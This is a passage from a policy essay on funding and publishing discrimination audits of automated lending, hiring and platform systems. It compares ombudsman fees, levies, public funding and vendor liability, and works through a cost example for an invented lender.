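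If the bank refuses access, the auditor's report should list what she asked for, what she didn't get and the reason the bank gave. Calling the result inconclusive would give a bank with a discriminatory system a reason to withhold its data. The office should use its legal powers to obtain the records, with a daily fine if necessary. If the bank still refuses, a court should be able to draw conclusions from the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2012 that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination, in a case brought by Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant in Germany. If the bank no longer has the records because it lawfully deleted them, the auditor should distinguish this from a refusal.

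### What to publish and what to withhold

The borrower should get everything about her own application, including the results of the reruns. The auditor can also tell her that the lender approved 14 of the 20 men most similar to her, but not what any of them earned. If only two or three men resemble her, even their results could identify them, so the auditor should describe that comparison in general terms.

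The public version should leave out the borrower's case unless she agrees to include it, and give approval rates only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten people. Even then, readers can sometimes work out one person's result by comparing groups. If a report gives the number of approvals among all 20 women who applied and among the 19 under sixty, subtracting one from the other shows whether the remaining woman was approved. The auditor has to check the tables together and merge or remove more groups where necessary, but she shouldn't let small groups disappear from the report. New York lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often meant Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The report can at least state that these groups were too small to test, and the office can combine their data over several years or lenders.

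The bank's formula can stay secret. The public needs the measures, the results and the reasons for the conclusion, while the regulator and the second auditor need the code and records to repeat the audit. The office should keep every public report at its own permanent web address. In New York, employers and auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same address as the old one, so the previous year's results disappeared.

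## Who should pay for the audits

Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when a central fund paid them a fixed fee, but somebody has to put money into such a fund. A refused borrower's request creates several costs, and one payer needn't bear them all. She may need an adviser to help her write the request, and the office has to read it and decide what to do. Auditing the lender's system is a single large cost, however many people ask for it, while checking each person's application is a small cost that recurs with every request. Even if someone else pays the auditor, the lender has to spend money finding records, keeping old versions of its model and answering the auditor's questions.

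### What auditors charge

Most auditors don't publish their prices, and those who do are trying to win customers. One seller, Bias Audit USA, advertises the yearly audit that New York City requires for hiring tools at $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three (Langley, 2026, *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*). Langley, who writes for the company, puts the going rate among independent auditors at $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool, and says large firms often charge low to middle five figures for complicated work. Another seller, SOMA, lists the New York audit at $9,000.

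An employer pays about $2,000 for impact ratios calculated from data it supplies. The auditor doesn't have to examine the justification for a rule, look for a less discriminatory model or rerun anyone's application. Even this basic audit costs about four times New York's maximum fine for a first violation, so an employer that expects to be caught no more than once saves money by skipping it.

A closer examination costs far more. The hiring software company pymetrics had academics study its code in 2020 under a $104,465 contract with Northeastern University. That was a research project, and a commercial auditor who had done similar work before might charge less. Nobody seems to advertise a price for the kind of audit a refused borrower needs, so any figure is a guess.

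### The lender's bill

The invented lender decided 10,000 applications last year and refused 4,300. Suppose 1% of the people it refused ask for an audit, which makes 43 requests, and an audit costs €20,000. If the office carried out a separate audit for each request, it would spend €860,000, or €86 for every application the lender received. If it audits the system once and spends €200 on each person's own file, it pays

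€20,000 + 43 × €200 = €28,600,

or €2.86 per application.

Each check is this cheap only because the auditor already has the records and a working copy of the system. The first check would cost much more on its own.

The cost per application depends more on the price of the audit than on the number of requests. If 5% of the refused applicants asked for an audit, there would be 215 requests. The pooled audit and the checks would then cost €63,000, or €6.30 per application, while separate audits would cost €4.3 million. A system that uses a large language model might cost €200,000 to audit, which would raise the original cost from €2.86 to €20.86 per application.

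The total should also include the cost of advice and re-checks. More people will want advice than will send a request, so we assume that 3% of the refused applicants (129 people) speak to an adviser. We also assume that a second auditor re-checks one audit in five.

| Cost | Invented price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people thinking of asking | 129 people at €50 | €6,450 |
| Screening the requests | 43 at €50 | €2,150 |
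| One audit of the system | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Individual checks | 43 at €200 | €8,600 |
| Re-checks by a second auditor | A fifth of €10,000 | €2,000 |
| The lender's own work | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| All costs | | €49,200 |

That is €4.92 per application. If the lender passed the whole bill on to the 5,700 people who got a loan, each would pay €8.63. A lender of this size can therefore afford to pay for audits on request with pooling, but this doesn't settle whether it should.

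### Charging the organisation for each case

The lender chose to automate its decisions and saves money by doing so. Only the lender can reduce the number of requests by repairing its system or giving better reasons for refusals, and charging it for each case gives it an incentive to do so.

The UK already makes banks and insurers pay when consumers take ordinary complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. The service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* sets the fee at £680 per case, below the expected average cost of £991.

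One objection to charging companies is that innocent ones pay too. A company normally owes the £680 fee even if the ombudsman rejects the complaint, so it can save money by giving £300 to someone with a weak case. A lender facing an audit fee might likewise approve a loan for anyone who mentions discrimination, so the office would never examine its system.

The ombudsman partly addresses this by waiving the first £2,000 of each company's fees every year. That covers almost three cases, so a firm with an occasional baseless complaint pays nothing. For audits, the office could also charge only for requests that pass its screening, and charge the same whether or not the lender settles. From 2027/28, subject to consultation and the financial regulator's approval, the ombudsman instead wants its fee to depend on how far a complaint progresses, which would reward companies for settling early. That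 is sensible for a dispute about a bank charge, but in a discrimination case it would reward the lender for settling before anyone had looked for a pattern.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts even more of the cost on companies. Under Article 21, someone whose post or account a platform has removed can take the dispute to a certified outside body, for free or for a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees. If she loses, she doesn't have to repay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, announced at its launch in 2024 that it would charge platforms €95 per case and users €5, which it would refund to users who won.

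These bodies can't bind the platform, and €95 pays for somebody to look at a post, not for a technical audit. The user also chooses the body, which earns money from each case, so one with a reputation for siding with users may attract more business. In Gujarat, the factories being audited chose their auditors and could hire lenient ones. An audit office should avoid both problems. If a single office receives all the requests and assigns the auditors, neither side can choose one likely to favor it.

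### A levy on everyone who uses such systems

The office has to pay staff to read requests, and the advice centres have to pay advisers, even in years with few requests. Case fees are a poor way to cover these costs, because an office that depended on them would lose income when lenders improved and would have a financial reason to accept more cases.

The Financial Ombudsman Service therefore also collects a compulsory levy from the companies it covers. In 2026/27 the levy is £86 million, about a third of the service's expected income. The levy can change quickly. The ombudsman raised it from £71 million the year before, mainly to pay for reforms and to cope with uncertain demand.

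Organisations could fund the audits through a levy based on how many automated decisions they make. Suppose an audit office needs €3 million a year, and organisations in its country make 10 million automated decisions a year about loans, jobs and benefits. The levy would be 30 cents per decision, so a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a year would pay €3,000.

Careful organisations will object that the levy makes them pay for careless ones. To some extent it does, although they also benefit when the public has reason to trust automated decisions. Charging organisations for each case on top of the levy makes the careless ones pay more.

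Finding out who owes the levy is harder. New York's employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their hiring tools, and a levy would give them another reason to decide that it doesn't. The office could charge every lender for all its credit decisions and refund those that prove their staff decide without software. Checking that proof would be easier than finding lenders that use software but don't report it.

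A levy also needs to raise more money when there are more audits to do. The UK's ICO gets most of its money for data protection from a yearly fee on organisations that handle personal data. Since February 2025 the fee has been £52, £78 or £3,763, depending mainly on the organisation's size. This is cheap for small firms, but the fee doesn't rise with the number of complaints an organisation attracts, which helps explain why the ICO has to ration its investigations.

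### Public money

Taxes pay for courts and labour inspectors, and there is a good case for funding audits the same way. Discrimination law protects everyone, including people who never apply for a loan, and a tax-funded auditor doesn't depend on income from the companies she examines. If the audited organisation is a public agency, the public pays either way. A fee charged to the Dutch tax administration, for example, would have moved money from one public account to another.

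But public funding would make taxpayers cover a cost that profitable lenders create. A government can also cut the office's budget or change what it may investigate, as the US government did with disparate impact. The EU's 2024 directives on equality bodies require countries to fund them adequately, but don't set an amount. A levy that goes straight to the office is harder to divert, though a hostile legislature could still abolish it.

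Public funding has to cover the technical work as well as the hearing. Robin Pocornie could bring her complaint about exam software to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for free, but nobody paid for an independent test of the software. An auditor could probably have run one for a few thousand euros.

The public budget should therefore pay for audits of public agencies, for setting up the office and for any shortfall in a year with unexpectedly many requests. Private organisations can pay the remaining cost of being audited through fees and the levy.

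### Charging the person who asks

Anyone can now use a chatbot to write a plausible accusation of discrimination in a minute. If the office charged a fee for each audit and refunded it to people who turned out to be right, it would discourage requests from people who have no real suspicion.

The ombudsman's experience offers some support for this. Claims firms and other professional representatives now pay £260 for a case they lose and £80 for one they win, once they have used up their own allowance of free cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service forecasts in its budget that complaints from them will fall from 38,200 in 2025/26 to 13,500 in 2026/27. It says the cases that do arrive have better evidence. Part of the overall fall in complaints is due to a separate compensation scheme for car loans rather than the fee.

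Claims firms bring many cases and can spread the risk across them, but a refused borrower can't. Britain tried charging individuals between 2013 and 2017, when taking a discrimination claim to a full hearing at an employment tribunal cost £1,200. Although a tribunal could order a losing employer to repay the fee, claims fell by about two-thirds. The share that succeeded didn't rise, as it should have if the fee had mainly deterred weak claims. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented people from getting justice.

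"Refund if right" is particularly unsuitable for audits because the borrower requests one to find out whether the lender discriminated against her. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the auditor will find discrimination, a refundable fee of €50 has an expected cost of €45. Even if she is right, the auditor might be unable to show it because the lender has too few applicants or has lost the old version of its model. The auditor might also find that the system penalises women in general but that this woman would have been refused anyway, and it would be absurd to keep her €50 when her request had exposed the problem.

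Individuals should therefore pay nothing, and the office can rely on screening to remove baseless requests. It could charge commercial claims firms that send requests in bulk, and recover costs from anyone who knowingly files a false request.

### Unions, charities and legal funds

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier in Oxfordshire, had worked for Uber Eats since 2019. The app required him to take photographs of himself, which face recognition software compared with his stored picture. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches". He claimed the checks were racially discriminatory. Britain's equality body, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), and the App Drivers and Couriers Union helped pay for his case, and he has said he couldn't have challenged such a large company without their support.

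The case shows why outside funders are valuable. A union that hears from many couriers can recognise a problem that each courier alone would blame on bad lighting, and it is free to take the worker's side. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the union argued that the number of selfies the app required amounted to racial harassment. A technical audit that only counted wrong matches might have missed this complaint.

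Manjang's claim was also a slow and expensive way to get an answer. The EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* gives the dates. Manjang brought the claim in October 2021. Uber asked the tribunal to throw it out or to make him pay a deposit to continue. The tribunal refused in May 2022 and largely confirmed its refusal in September 2023. A 17-day final hearing was scheduled for November 2024, but the two sides settled that March.

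Uber Eats let Manjang back on the app, though it never fully explained why, and he later got a payment. The company didn't admit liability, as the EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* notes, and the tribunal never ruled on whether the software works worse for black couriers. A technical test of the software would almost certainly have cost less than preparing for a 17-day hearing, and other couriers could have used the result.

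A borrower who challenged a loan refusal in England would have to sue the bank in the county court, and could have to pay the bank's legal costs if she lost. In an employment tribunal, each side usually pays only its own lawyers. A charity that supported the borrower would therefore need to plan for the possibility that it might have to pay the bank's costs.

Funders of this kind can pay for only a few cases, so they choose those that might change the law or attract attention, and an ordinary refusal rarely does either. They could support more people if they didn't have to pay for the audit. They would then spend their money on advice and representation, and on the rare case in which someone has to take a lender or the office to court.

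### An expert whom the workers choose and the platform pays

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), also requires some companies to pay for the other side's expert. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Under Article 13, a platform must inform and consult workers' representatives when it plans to introduce an automated system for monitoring workers or making decisions about them, or to change one substantially. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice if they need one to form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's expenses, provided they are "proportionate".

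Under this directive, whoever pays the expert doesn't choose her, which avoids the main fault of Gujarat's old system. The workers choose her to advise them, so she isn't neutral, but the platform's own engineers aren't either. It also helps that she can object to a proxy before the system has rejected anyone.

A courier who thinks the app has discriminated against him doesn't have this right. He can ask the platform to explain and review the decision, and it must reply within two weeks, but it doesn't have to pay for anyone to help him. Platforms must also evaluate at least every two years how their automated decisions affect workers, including whether workers get equal treatment. The representatives take part in that evaluation, but they have no right to a paid expert for it either.

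*The Platform Work Directive*, a trade union guide (Wray, 2026), points out that the consultation right covers only workers with an employment relationship. A platform that treats its couriers as self-employed could therefore owe them nothing under Article 13, at least until a court or an inspector reclassifies them, which the directive makes easier. Wray asks governments to extend the right to an expert to all the directive's rules on algorithms. National laws can go further than the directive, so a country could add individual complaints.

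Most EU countries haven't yet put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four that met it are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The EU can have late countries fined, but a worker generally can't enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company.

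Article 13 is too new to show whether platforms will pay willingly or argue over what "proportionate" means. A fixed schedule of fees would prevent many of those arguments. Article 13's approach could be extended to lending, so that a large bank introducing a new scoring model would pay for an expert chosen by a consumer or women's organisation. Audits on request would still be needed, because some problems appear only once the system is in use.

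### Dividing the bill between organisation and vendor

If a vendor built the system, the vendor should normally pay for the audit of the model, since only the vendor can fix the model and one audit can serve all its clients. The organisation using the system should pay for checking individual applications and whatever it controls, such as the cut-off score, the accuracy of its data and how its staff use the results.

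Employers can save a great deal by sharing an audit. Fortune (2026) describes a study of more than 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from pymetrics. If those employers had split the $104,465 that pymetrics paid for its 2020 audit, each would have owed about $670, or less than 3 cents per application. The real cost would be higher because the auditor would need to break the results down by employer and position. Results in the study differed between positions, so an auditor who looked only at the vendor's totals could miss a job for which the software rejects far more black applicants. Each employer can reasonably pay for its own part of this analysis.

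New York lets the vendor commission the audit as long as the employer has contributed its data. In CFO (2023), a magazine for finance executives, the head of an auditing firm advises smaller companies to get the vendor to take on the audit, because they won't have enough data for a real one. He is right about the data, but a small company has little bargaining power. A large vendor can require its clients by contract to pay for every audit, including one that finds a fault in the vendor's own model.

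The law should therefore prohibit such clauses and make the organisation and the vendor jointly liable for the bill. The office could then collect the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. Many EU countries already do something similar when a subcontractor fails to pay wages, and the Platform Work Directive calls for such rules, where appropriate, for workers hired through an intermediary. Joint liability would keep the organisation and the vendor from sending the office back and forth, as Workday and its customers did with the plaintiffs. The office should pay the auditor first and collect the money later, so that her fee doesn't depend on how the dispute ends.

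The audit's findings can settle most disagreements about the final division of the cost. If the model itself penalises part-time work, the vendor pays. If the model is fair but the lender set a stricter cut-off for part-timers, the lender pays.

These rules would split the invented lender's bill of €49,200 three ways. The levy would pay for advice, screening and re-checks (€10,600), the vendor for the audit of the system (€20,000), and the lender for the individual checks and its own work (€18,600, before any allowance). The vendor will pass its share on in its prices, but if it has 20 clients of similar size, that adds only about €1,000 to the lender's costs. A lender that built its own system would pay the whole €20,000 itself.

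### Small organisations

A lender that receives 100 applications a year and refuses 43 of them would get one audit request every two or three years if 1% of refused applicants asked for one. A separate audit of this lender would cost €20,000, or €200 per application, and would cover too few people for the applicant to learn much about how the lender treats women in general.

If the lender bought its system, a shared audit solves both problems. Suppose 50 such lenders use the same model. Each would pay €400 of the €20,000, and the auditor could examine 5,000 applicants together, enough for a good chance of detecting a gap of about five percentage points. Once she has a working copy of the model, checking the decision about the person who complained costs another €200, which an allowance should cover. At 30 cents per decision, the lender's levy would be €30 a year.

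Pooling the applicants can hide a problem at one lender, such as a loan officer who overrules the system more often for men. Only the individual check protects against that, so small organisations shouldn't be exempt from it.

Some small organisations build their own systems, and these are often simple. If a lender uses a spreadsheet that adds and subtracts points, an auditor can read the rules in an afternoon, much as the Finnish tribunal could read how many points Svea Ekonomi gave to men and women. A small firm that trains its own complicated model may be unable to afford the audit, and has no other users to share the cost with. It could borrow the money from the levy, but a firm that can't pay for an audit at all should probably use a simpler system.

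A small-firm allowance would cost the office little, because it could waive the case fees of thousands of small organisations and still collect most of its fee income. The Financial Ombudsman Service expects about 100 businesses to account for more than 80% of its cases. Requests for audits would probably be concentrated in the same way, since a few large lenders and employers make most of the decisions.
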